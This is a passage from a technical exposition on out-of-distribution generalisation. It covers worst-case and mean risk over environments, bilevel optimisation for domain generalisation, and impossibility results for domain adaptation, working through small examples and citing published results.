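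One way to justify the probabilities is to choose the training environments at random. Eastwood and colleagues describe picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and then using the predictor in all US hospitals. $Q$ is then the uniform distribution over all US hospitals, so nobody has to guess it. They acknowledge that environments are rarely independent draws in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals may open. A random sample can also miss rare environments. If 1% of hospitals are unusual, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, so it provides little information about the 99% quantile.

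Choosing a rule by its mean risk sometimes requires only a rough idea of the probabilities. To choose between colour and digit, for example, one only needs to know whether more than 13% of environments are reversed. In Wald's theory, under fairly general conditions, a minimax rule also minimises the mean risk under the "least favourable" distribution, the one for which the lowest attainable mean risk is highest. In the two-bit example, any share of reversed environments from 13% to 80% is least favourable, since the lowest attainable mean risk is then 0.25 and the digit rule attains it. Someone who chooses the digit rule to minimise the maximum risk therefore acts as if at least 13% of environments were reversed.

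### How wide to make the environment set

The maximum needs no probabilities, but it makes the contents of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ all the more important, because a single added environment can change the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues want a very wide set, with hypothetical environments as well as real ones, even some in which the Sun has gone out. In their first example, an input $X_1$ causes the label and the label causes a second input $X_2$:

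$$Y=X_1+\text{noise},\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise}.$$

The set includes environments in which something else fixes $X_2$ at an arbitrary value, such as a million. Any linear rule that puts weight on $X_2$ therefore has unbounded maximum risk. Only the rule that predicts $Y$ by $X_1$ alone has a finite maximum risk.

Here only one rule minimises the maximum risk over a wide set of environments, but this depends on two restrictions that Arjovsky and colleagues place on the set. The relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ stays the same in every environment, and the noise in $Y$ has bounded variance. If that variance were unbounded, every rule would have an infinite maximum risk, and there would be no basis for choosing between them.

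In the two-bit example, minimising the maximum risk also fails if $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is too wide. Suppose it contains, for every environment, a copy with all labels reversed. A rule that is wrong 25% of the time in one environment is then wrong 75% of the time in its copy. Every rule has a maximum risk of at least 0.5, so none does better than tossing a coin. Dwork and colleagues describe this limit by the smallest error that a single predictor in the class can achieve in every environment, which is 0.5 here. They assume that this error is reasonably small, since at 0.5 no predictor does well in every environment.

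If the set of environments is too narrow, a worst-case guarantee over it may not cover the test environment. Suppose the set contains only the two training environments of the original two-bit example, where colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time. The colour rule then has the lower maximum risk, 0.20 against 0.25. Freni and colleagues prove that a predictor's largest risk over the training environments is also its largest risk over all mixtures of them, because the risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks. They show the same for regret. But any mixture of these two environments has a colour error between 10% and 20%, so the result does not cover a test environment where the colour error is 90%.

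Baselines do not solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, minimising the largest training risk minus fixed baselines leads to a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks, where small changes to the predictor have no first-order effect on the sum. The baselines change only the weights. In the two-bit example, every weighted average of the colour rule's training risks lies between 0.10 and 0.20, below the digit rule's 0.25.

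Choosing between these two rules requires judging whether the colour error could exceed 25% in any environment that matters, which can't be determined from the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation instead covers every distribution within some radius of the training distribution, but someone still has to choose the radius.

Minimising the largest training risk does not always reduce the largest test risk. Eastwood and colleagues trained classifiers on camera-trap pictures from 243 locations and tested them at 48 others. Group DRO, which minimises the largest risk over the training environments, had a largest test loss of 5.54, compared with 5.25 for ERM, and a higher mean loss, at 1.73 against 1.31. Their own method, set to the 99% quantile, had a largest loss of 3.55 and a mean of 0.99. It fits a smooth curve to the training risks, with a tail that extends beyond the largest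 one observed, and so allows for test environments worse than any in training. Its lower mean was unexpected, because ERM aims to minimise the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 locations may be too few for a reliable comparison, or that the test locations were harder than random draws would have been.

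## The bilevel problem: fit on training environments, judge on the test environment

The summaries in the previous section rank predictors by their test risks, but a model builder can't pick a predictor directly from that ranking. The model builder makes choices such as the features, the penalty on large weights or the weighting of the data, and training returns the predictor with the lowest training loss under those choices. Finding the choices that give the lowest test risk is a **bilevel problem**, an optimisation problem whose constraint is the solution of another optimisation problem.

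### Two nested minimisations

Let the **design variable** $u$ stand for whatever the builder fixes before training, and let $w$ be the parameters that training adjusts. The problem is

$$\min_{u}\;R^{\text{test}}\big(w^*(u)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(u)\in\arg\min_{w}L^{\text{train}}(u,w).$$

The **inner problem**, on the right, is ordinary training with the design held fixed. The **outer problem**, on the left, compares designs by the test risk of the predictor each one produces. If there are several possible test environments, $R^{\text{test}}$ can be any of the earlier summaries, such as the largest risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

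The design variable can be, for example, a representation, in which case the inner problem fits only the classifier on top, as in invariant risk minimisation (covered below). It can also be the starting point of training, which matters only when training stops early or when several predictors tie for the lowest training loss. A third option is a set of weights on the training examples, as in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (2023). One argument for using weights is that overfitting is less likely when there are fewer values to choose. The image collection CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples to weight, while the network ResNet-18 has 11.4 million parameters.

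Anyone with the training data can solve the inner problem, at least approximately. Solving the outer problem also requires labelled examples from the test environment, or knowledge of its distribution. In domain generalisation the builder has neither, so they cannot calculate the outer objective for even one design.

A builder who has a small labelled sample from the test environment can estimate the outer objective. In *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization*, Grangier, Ablin and Hannun (2023) consider a large general dataset and a small one that represents the intended use. They train a small network to weight the general examples so that the main model, trained on the weighted data, does well on the small dataset. This method beat existing ones in some, but not all, of their experiments on language modelling, translation and image classification.

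### Differences from ERM, min-max problems and hyperparameter tuning

ERM has one level. If the outer problem used the same training loss as the inner one, the two would merge into a single minimisation over $u$ and $w$. For example, a builder who chose a penalty to minimise training error would always set it to zero.

A min-max problem has two players but one loss. In Group DRO, the learner chooses $w$ to reduce a weighted average of the training risks, and an opponent chooses the weights to increase it. In a bilevel problem, the design variable can also be a set of weights on the data, but the builder chooses them to reduce a second loss, the test risk. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem*, consider the second level one reason bilevel problems are harder to analyse.

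Ordinary hyperparameter tuning has two levels and two losses. For example, the builder fits a model for each penalty and keeps the one with the lowest error on validation data. But if the validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, that error estimates $R^{\text{train}}$. Like the earlier held-out check on the colour rule, it provides no information about the shift term.

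Ding and colleagues allow the two levels to have different distributions. They bound the gap between the outer loss on the available sample and the expected outer loss on fresh data from the same outer distribution. In the most favourable case they study, where both losses are strongly convex, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the outer sample. If that sample comes from one of the training environments, the bound applies to that environment and not to a third one.

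### Holding out a training environment

The usual substitute for the missing test data is to hold out some of the environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$, fit the model on the others, and judge it on the held-out ones. Both levels then use available data. A one-parameter example shows how much the answer can depend on which environment is held out.

Suppose there are three training environments, A, B and C. In each, $Y$ equals a slope times $X$ plus noise, with slopes 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The mean of $X^2$ is 1 in every environment. The predictor is $wX$, and the builder fits $w$ by ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$. The design variable is $\lambda$.

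With unlimited data and equal shares of the environments used for fitting, the inner problem is to minimise $(w-\bar b)^2+\lambda w^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar b$ is the average slope in those environments. The solution is

$$w^*(\lambda)=\frac{\bar b}{1+\lambda}.$$

In a held-out environment with slope $b$, the mean squared error is $(b-w)^2$ plus the noise. The best penalty therefore makes $w^*(\lambda)$ equal to $b$, which gives $\lambda=\bar b/b-1$.

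| Held out | Slope there | Average slope in the other two | Best $\lambda$ | $w$ after refitting on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

Holding out A suggests strong shrinkage, holding out B suggests none, and holding out C suggests a negative penalty, which rewards large weights. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that a negative penalty can also be optimal in ridge regression with many features, under covariate shift or concept shift.

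If the test environment has a slope of 1, the errors of the three refitted predictors exceed the noise by 0.04, 1 and 9. If the slope is 3, they exceed it by 4.84, 1 and 1. In the second case, the penalty chosen by holding out C does no better than no penalty, because it corrected for an average slope of 1.5, while the refit starts from an average of 2.

The builder could instead choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error over the three splits. This gives $\lambda \approx 0.14$ and a refitted $w$ of 1.76. Because the splits need opposite corrections, the compromise is close to fitting the pooled data without a penalty. Tuning on i.i.d. validation data from the pool would give exactly $\lambda=0$.

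### Meta-learning for domain generalisation

In larger problems there is no formula for $w^*(u)$, and solving the inner problem afresh for each design is expensive. **Meta-learning** methods, which use many learning tasks to improve how a model learns, offer a cheaper approximation. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) describes their use in domain generalisation as bilevel optimisation. An early example is the algorithm that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, call MLDG. It repeats four steps:

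1. Split the training environments into a fitting set and a held-out set, with a new split each time. Let $F(w)$ be the average loss on the first and $G(w)$ the average loss on the second.
2. Take one trial step of gradient descent on the fitting set, $w'=w-\alpha\nabla F(w)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Calculate the held-out loss at the new parameters, $G(w')$.
4. Go back to $w$ and change it so as to reduce $F(w)+\beta\,G(w')$, where $\beta$ sets the importance of the held-out loss.

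The fourth step has to take into account that $w'$ depends on $w$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla F(w)+\beta\,\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2F(w)\big)\,\nabla G(w').$$

The matrix in brackets describes how the end of the trial step, $w'$, moves when its start, $w$, moves. With a single parameter, it is the number $1-\alpha F''(w)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $F''$ is 2, moving $w$ by a small amount moves $w'$ by 0.8 times as much. Because of this matrix, the method requires second derivatives of the loss, which ordinary training does not need.

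MLDG solves the nested problem only loosely. Li and colleagues replace the inner minimisation with one gradient step from $w$, and use $w$ itself as the final model in the test environment, without a further step.

A first-order expansion shows what the trial step adds. For small $\alpha$, the objective is approximately

$$F(w)+\beta\,G(w)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(w)\cdot\nabla G(w).$$

The first two terms amount to training on all the environments. The third rewards parameters at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that helps in one set of environments also helps in the other.

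Li and colleagues tested the method on PACS, which contains 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 70.0% over the four choices of test style, compared with 67.2% for the same network trained on pooled data. Setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the trial step and leaves a weighted sum of the two losses, gave 67.9%, so most of the gain came from the trial step. Accuracy improved most on sketches, from 53.1% to 59.0%. The results are for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and Li and colleagues do not report how much they varied between training runs.

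### When the pretend shift can stand for the real one

The held-out risk only has to favour a design that also does well in the test environment; it need not equal the test risk. The two-bit example shows how this can fail. Let the design variable be the bit that the classifier may use. If the builder fits on the first training environment and judges on the second, the colour has a risk of 0.20 and the digit 0.25. With the roles reversed, the risks are 0.10 and 0.25. Both splits select the colour, which is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

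If we add a third training environment where the colour is wrong 40% of the time, holding it out selects the digit, which has a risk of 0.25 against 0.40 for the colour. Averaging the held-out risks over all three splits still selects the colour, at 0.233 against 0.25 for the digit, but comparing the largest held-out risks selects the digit. The pretend test therefore works here only if some training environment differs enough from the others, in the same respect as the test environment, and the summary of the held-out risks gives that environment enough weight. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) also lists a lack of diversity among the training tasks as one of the main difficulties.

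The substitution is easiest to justify when the training and test environments are independent draws from one meta-distribution. A held-out environment is then the same kind of random draw as the test environment, although the builder fits on fewer environments than are available. Li and colleagues came close to this in another experiment, in which a simulated agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They picked six of nine pole lengths at random for training and tested on the other three. In each iteration, the algorithm fitted on four of the six training lengths and judged on the other two. The average reward at the new lengths was 165 out of a possible 200, compared with 97 for pooled training, whose results varied widely between repetitions. The photograph and sketch environments in PACS were not drawn at random from a common list, so the resemblance between the pretend shift and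 the real one is an assumption there.

With a single training environment, there is nothing to hold out, so some methods create artificial environments. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, alter the training images in five ways, for instance by shifting the colours or rotating and shearing the picture. The inner problem fits the main network on the original images. The outer problem adjusts a second network, which summarises the style of a batch of images for the main network, to reduce the loss on the altered images. As in MLDG, one gradient step replaces the inner minimisation.

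Trained only on the photographs in PACS, Heidari and colleagues' method averaged 65.3% on the other three styles, against 64.1% for the best earlier method. That difference is smaller than the typical variation between their runs on a single style. Trained on MNIST and tested on four other collections of digits, it averaged 82.7%, against 80.1% for the best earlier method and 49.3% for ERM. They note that most methods for this setting do better in test environments that resemble the altered images. They designed theirs to reduce this dependence, but its results still vary greatly with the test environment. On a harder collection with 345 kinds of object, it reached 43.1% on paintings and 7.1% on quick line drawings, the best result in each case.

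Repeated use also makes a held-out environment less informative. Once the outer problem has adjusted the design to it thousands of times, the environment is effectively part of the training data. In the experiments in *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026), too many iterations at either level reduced the validation error while the test error rose.

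### Learning the training distribution or the robustness settings

If the builder knows the test distributions, the outer problem needs no substitute. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, assume this and treat the training distribution as the design variable. They have scientific computing in mind, where a researcher can obtain the correct output for any chosen input, for example by running a slow simulation. The outer objective is the mean squared error over a known family of test distributions. The target function is the same under every distribution, so the only shift is covariate shift.

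With unlimited data and a free choice of distribution, training on the average of the test distributions solves this problem, because it makes the inner and outer losses identical. The problem is harder when the choice is restricted. Guerra and colleagues searched only among Gaussian distributions with a fixed mean. They used ten test distributions and scaled the error so that always predicting zero gives 1. Optimising the training distribution reduced the error from 0.754 to 0.144 for one function of five variables, but for another function, of three variables, the error was still 0.872 after optimisation. The search also uses function evaluations, and they describe the gains as "more modest" once these are counted.

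Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use validation data to decide how cautious training should be, without assuming that the test distribution is known. Their data fall into groups, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photographs. The inner problem fits the last layer of a network by a form of Group DRO in which an opponent can make two changes. It can move weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and it can shift each example's representation, up to a certain radius, in the direction that increases the loss most. The outer problem chooses the limits on both changes, along with the rest of the network, to minimise the largest group loss on the validation data, so each level is a min-max problem.

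In the test on celebrity photographs, the blond men wore no glasses in the training and validation data, and all of them wore glasses in the test data. The bilevel method with learned radii reached 82.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 59.2% for Group DRO and 72.4% for an earlier method that also uses radii but sets them by trial and error. With the radii fixed at zero, the bilevel method reached 77.0%, so most of its gain over Group DRO did not depend on them. Finding a radius by grid search within the bilevel method gave 82.5%, so learning the radii mainly saved the effort of a search.

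The gain is notable because the validation data did not contain the test shift. In a version of Colored MNIST where the validation data did contain it, with the smallest group of digits rotated in both the validation and the test data, the method reached 74.2%, against 72.7% for the earlier method with radii. But the outer problem also trains most of the network on the validation data, so part of the improvement may come from this extra training. On a dataset of online comments, the version with one learned radius for all groups raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 59.5% but lowered average accuracy from 88.0% to 78.5%.

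Shen and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst-group risk. The bound depends on the sizes of the smallest training and validation groups, but it has no term for a change within a group between validation and test, such as the glasses.

### Several inner minimisers

In the ridge example, each penalty gives exactly one predictor. When a model has more parameters than training examples, as in the earlier linear problem, many parameter settings can tie for the lowest training loss, and the outer value of a design depends on which one training finds.

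A variant of the two-bit example shows this. Both bits always equal the label in training, and the predictor is $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ with squared loss. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ has zero training loss. In the test environment, the digit bit $X_1$ is still right but the colour bit $X_2$ is always reversed, so the prediction is $(w_1-w_2)Y$ and the test loss is $(1-(w_1-w_2))^2$. Among the weights with zero training loss, the test loss is 0 for $(1,0)$, 1 for $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and 4 for $(0,1)$, and it has no upper limit.

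Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount here, because the two inputs are identical in training. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its initial value, and the starting point alone determines the test loss. Starting from zero leads to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) discusses two classical ways to complete the definition of such a problem. The **optimistic** version assumes that training finds the inner minimiser with the lowest outer loss, and the **pessimistic** version assumes that it finds the one with the highest. In the example, the test loss is 0 under the optimistic version and infinite under the pessimistic version. Neither version describes common training algorithms, which do not use the outer loss to choose among the inner minimisers.

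In practice, the result depends on how the algorithm alternates between the levels. A **cold start** trains the inner model from the same initial parameters after every change to the design. A **warm start**, which is more common and takes less computation, continues from the current parameters. Vicol and colleagues compared the two on a task where the design variable is a tiny artificial dataset, optimised so that a model trained on it can classify real MNIST digits. With a single artificial image, a warm start produced a linear classifier with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for a cold start. But a new classifier trained from scratch on the final warm-start image reached only 12.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The warm-start classifier had been trained on a long sequence of changing images, and its weights retained information from all of them.

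This experiment involves no change of environment, but it matters for any method that tunes a design on held-out environments. A low held-out loss under a warm start is specific to the parameters that training reached, so retraining the model with the same design may give a very different loss.

Non-uniqueness also affects the gradient that the outer problem needs. If the inner minimiser is unique and the losses are smooth, it changes with the design according to

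$$\frac{dw^*}{du}=-H^{-1}M,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the inner loss with respect to $w$, and $M$ the mixed second derivatives with respect to $w$ and $u$. In the variant above, the inner loss is flat in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, so $H$ has no inverse. Most studies of bilevel optimisation avoid the difficulty by assuming a single inner minimiser, as *A Primal-Dual Approach to Bilevel Optimization with Multiple Inner Minima* (2022) points out.

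A penalty can make the minimiser unique without making it a good one. In the variant, penalising both weights equally gives equal weights, and so a test loss of 1, however strong the penalty. Penalising only the colour weight gives $(1,0)$ and a test loss of 0, but nothing in the training data indicates which bit to penalise.

*Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2024) introduced another approach, which is to minimise over functions instead of parameters. Many parameter settings can represent the same function, and under squared loss the best function is unique. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive error bounds for bilevel regression with wide two-layer networks, assuming that the inputs have the same distribution at both levels. Without that assumption, uniqueness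 is not enough, because two functions count as the same if they agree on the training inputs. In the variant, "follow the digit" and "follow the colour" agree on every training input but give opposite answers on every test input.

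## What cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the test environment

In the last variant of the two-bit example, a better training algorithm would not reveal whether the digit rule or the colour rule is right, because the training data would be the same in either case. The same problem arises well beyond this example, and it limits what anyone can prove about out-of-distribution risk.

### Two worlds with the same training data

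Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, have identical training environments and the same distribution of test inputs. But every test input labelled 1 in world A is labelled 0 in world B, and vice versa.

1. The learner sees only training data, which have the same distribution in both worlds. It therefore chooses its predictor $f$ in the same way in both.
2. On any test input, $f$ gives one of the two labels, which is right in one world and wrong in the other. Hence $R_A(f)+R_B(f)=1$.
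3. This equation holds for every $f$, so it also holds on average over training sets and over any random choices the learner makes. Two numbers that add up to 1 cannot both be below one half, so in at least one world the expected risk is 0.5 or more.

In that world, the learner does no better than a coin toss. This holds for any sample size, and additional training environments help only if the two worlds differ in at least one of them. If the worlds disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of the test inputs, the learner's risks in the two worlds add up to at least $\delta$, so the larger risk is at least $\delta/2$.

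A particular predictor may still do very well, as the digit rule does in the two-bit variant, but the training data alone cannot guarantee that the learner will choose it. An assumption that excludes one of the two worlds removes this obstacle.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel happens to be always red, then tested on photographs in which that pixel is yellow. Let $x_1$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $x_2$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network may have learned $x_1$, as intended, or $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The two rules agree on every training photograph, because $x_2$ is 0 there, but on the test photographs the second rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

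Restricting the learner to a small class of predictors does not help. A class containing only these two rules has a VC dimension of 1, so the i.i.d. bound is very tight for it, but the learner still cannot tell which rule to use on pictures with a yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail this way. They use the example to show that the standard theory can't explain why practical systems don't.

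The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the puzzle in 1946. In one version, an object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every observation of a green emerald so far fits "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours from that date on.

Counting all the labellings gives a more general version, one of the "no free lunch" theorems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ labellings fit the data. For any unseen input, each of the $k$ labels occurs in $k^{n-m-1}$ of them. Averaged over all the labellings that fit, every predictor is therefore right on an unseen input with probability $1/k$, however it uses the data.

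In one example, a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and the learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each value from 0 to 18.

Most of these functions look like random noise, which people do not expect to meet in practice. A more useful question is whether guarantees are possible if the test environment must resemble the training environment in some specified way.

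### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this question for a learner with labelled examples from one training environment and unlabelled inputs from the test environment. They examined three assumptions that researchers often make:

- **Similar inputs.** The two input distributions are close, in the sense that any region where two predictors in the class disagree has nearly the same probability under both.
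- **A good joint predictor.** Some predictor in the class has a low risk in both environments.
- **Covariate shift.** The probability of each label given the input is the same in both environments.

A set of assumptions is sufficient if some learner can use it to get as close as desired to the best predictor in the class, with high probability. The number of samples the learner needs must not depend on the particular pair of environments.

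| Assumptions | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs and covariate shift | No |
| A good joint predictor and covariate shift | No |
| Similar inputs and a good joint predictor | Yes |

The positive result in the last row is older, and the next section explains it. Covariate shift is the most popular of the three assumptions, but it cannot replace either of the others, and it is unnecessary when both of them hold.

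The proof for the first row spaces points closely and evenly along a line. Training inputs fall only on the odd-numbered points, and all have the label 0. Test inputs fall only on the even-numbered points, which all have the label 0 in one world and the label 1 in the other. With a thousand points of each kind, the share of training inputs in any interval differs from the share of test inputs by at most 0.001, so the inputs are similar. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both environments and so none changes its label. But the training labels and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both worlds, so any learner has an error of at least one half in one of them.

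The predictors in this example are thresholds, which give the label 1 below some point on the line and 0 above it. If we assume that a good joint predictor exists, we rule out the world where the test labels are 1, because no threshold does well on both the training and the test points there. "Always 0" would then be the right answer.

For the second row, suppose training inputs lie between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.85, 0 from there to 0.95, and 1 again above 0.95. All test inputs lie above 0.95. In one world, every test label is 1, and the predictor "always 1" has a risk of 0.10 in training and 0 in the test. In the other, every test label is 0, and the threshold at 0.85 has a risk of 0.05 in training and 0 in the test. Both worlds therefore have a good joint predictor, but the learner cannot determine which world it is in. Above 0.95, the training and test inputs again alternate between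 odd and even points, so covariate shift holds.

The same example shows the danger of reweighting, a common method that gives more weight to training examples from regions where test inputs are frequent. ERM chooses the threshold at 0.85 because it has the lowest training error. Reweighting uses mainly the training examples above 0.95, so it chooses "always 1". Reweighting gets every test input right in the first world and every one wrong in the second, while ERM does the opposite.

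### How much data covariate shift requires

In these constructions, the training and test inputs never coincide. One could instead require every possible test input to be reasonably common in training. If the labels do not change either, a large enough training sample must reveal them, but Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the sample needed can be impractically large.

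Their result even lets the learner know a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect predictor for the test environment. Let $|\mathcal{X}|$ be the number of possible inputs, $s$ the number of labelled training examples and $t$ the number of unlabelled test inputs. Every input must be at least half as likely in training as in the test. As stated in Ben-David (2012), *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, no algorithm can then guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon+\delta<\tfrac12$, if

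$$s+t<\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ and a million possible inputs, the right-hand side is about 775. With 100-bit inputs, it is about 870 trillion. Under the i.i.d. assumption, by contrast, the sample size needed for a class of VC dimension 1 does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, all equally likely in training. Half are labelled 1 and half 0, without any pattern. The test environment contains either only inputs labelled 1 or only inputs labelled 0, so either "always 1" or "always 0" is perfect. The learner can find out which only if some test input also appears in its labelled sample. With 500 labelled examples and 500 test inputs, there are 250,000 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the chance of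 any match is at most 25%. With 2,500 of each, the learner can expect about six matches.

Ben-David and Urner also describe settings where most of the data can be unlabelled. In these settings, the labelled sample can be as small as in ordinary learning if there are enough unlabelled test inputs, so unlabelled test data are provably useful.

Any method for domain generalisation is also a method for domain adaptation that ignores the unlabelled inputs, so all these negative results apply to it. Domain generalisation can also need far more data. In the case with a million inputs, a learner without test inputs has to memorise the labels it sees and guess the others. It needs about 1.6 million labelled examples to reduce its expected error to 10%, whereas 5,000 examples are more than enough for a learner that has test inputs.

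### Averaging over possible worlds

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case theorems give too much weight to hard but rare problems. They instead assume a probability distribution over problems, each consisting of a training distribution, a test distribution and a correct labelling. The learner knows the distribution over problems and tries to minimise its average test risk.

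They show that the best learner discards every labelling that contradicts the training labels, updates the probabilities of the rest, and gives each test input its most probable label. The remaining risk depends on how uncertain the test labels still are. If worlds A and B have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best learner predicts A's labels and has an average risk of 0.1. If they are equally likely, every learner has an average risk of 0.5.

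This makes precise how prior knowledge helps, but the 0.9 cannot come from the training data. The training data are equally likely in both worlds, so observing them does not change the ratio of the worlds' probabilities. The assumption about the test environment is now part of the prior distribution.

### Random environments and predictions with several labels

Another way to limit the possibilities is to assume that the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same meta-distribution. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) combine this assumption with predictors that can return several labels. The two-worlds argument does not apply to such a predictor, because it can answer "cat or dog", which is right in both worlds. That answer is useless, however, so Tsibulsky et al. look for the smallest sets that are still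 reliable.

In their main case, a predictor succeeds in an environment if, for every label, the set it predicts includes that label for more than, say, 90% of the examples that have it. If each patient is an environment for a diagnostic system, success limits how often the system misses any one disease. The goal is to infer from success in the training environments that failures will be rare in new ones. As with ordinary ERM, this inference has to hold for every predictor in the class at once, a property called **uniform convergence**.

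Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that uniform convergence over environments holds exactly when a version of the VC dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of environments in which predictors from the class can produce every pattern of success and failure. For linear predictors, it is at most twice the number of labels when the input is a single measurement, and infinite when the input has two or more. When it is infinite, there are cases, for any number of training environments, where a predictor succeeds in all of them but often fails elsewhere. Informally, this is because an input consists of a fixed number of measurements, while describing an arbitrary distribution takes infinitely many numbers.

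A restriction on the environments restores the guarantee. Suppose that the inputs with a given label have a Gaussian distribution in every environment, and that its covariance matrix, which describes the spread and correlation of the measurements, is the same everywhere up to a scale factor. The means can vary freely. With $d$ measurements and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels, a number of training environments proportional to

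$$\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|^2\big(d+\ln(|\mathcal{Y}|/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then suffices. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any linear predictor that succeeds in all of them fails in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new environments. This version of the result assumes unlimited data within each environment.

Learning is still possible when uniform convergence fails. For a predictor fixed in advance, the success rate in randomly drawn environments is still a reliable estimate of its success rate in others drawn the same way. Tsibulsky and colleagues' method also worked on real data, which probably do not satisfy the Gaussian condition. On satellite images of three types of land use, it reached the 90% target in 72% of new environments, compared with 8% for ERM, and returned 1.1 labels on average in a typical environment. On tissue scans from cancer patients, it reached the target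 in 71% of new environments, compared with 63% for ERM, but this difference is within the variation between runs.

### When the training data partly identify the risk

The training data often rule out many possible worlds but leave more than one. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this case in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. They take all the models that fit the training distributions, find the largest test risk a predictor could have under any of them, and look for the predictor that makes this risk smallest. This smallest value is the best worst-case guarantee any algorithm can give. For worlds A and B, it is 0.5.

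They calculate it for a linear model in which

$$X^e=A^e+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta\cdot X^e+\xi.$$

The shift $A^e$ differs between environments, while the coefficients $\beta$ and the distribution of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$ stay the same. The two noise terms can be correlated, for example because a hidden cause affects both $X$ and $Y$, so ordinary regression does not recover $\beta$. Shifts between the training environments identify $\beta$ only in the directions in which the inputs shifted. If one measurement never shifted in training, the data are compatible with many values of its coefficient.

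Suppose that this coefficient could be anything from −1 to 1, that the measurement has a variance of 1 when it does not shift, and that a weight of 0.5 gives the best predictions in training. In the test environment, the measurement may shift by an amount whose mean square is at most $\gamma$. Apart from a constant, the formula of Kostin and colleagues for the worst-case risk of a predictor with weight $w$ on this measurement becomes

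$$\gamma\,(1+|w|)^2+(w-0.5)^2.$$

The first term is the error from the shift when the true coefficient is as far from $w$ as possible. The second is the added error from departing from the best training weight. Without a shift, the best $w$ is 0.5. It falls to about 0.36 at $\gamma=0.1$ and is zero from $\gamma=0.5$ upwards, so the best predictor then ignores the measurement. At $\gamma=10$, ignoring the measurement gives a worst-case error of 10.25, compared with 22.5 for keeping the training weight.

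Kostin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. The best achievable worst-case risk grows in proportion to the size of shifts in new directions, and when these shifts are large, the best predictor does not use those directions. The result requires an upper limit on the coefficients, like the 1 in the example, because the worst-case risk can otherwise be infinite.

They also show that anchor regression, which is designed to withstand larger versions of the shifts seen in training, can lose its advantage when the shifts are new. If all the test shifts are in new directions, anchor regression's worst-case risk grows as fast as that of least squares on the pooled data.

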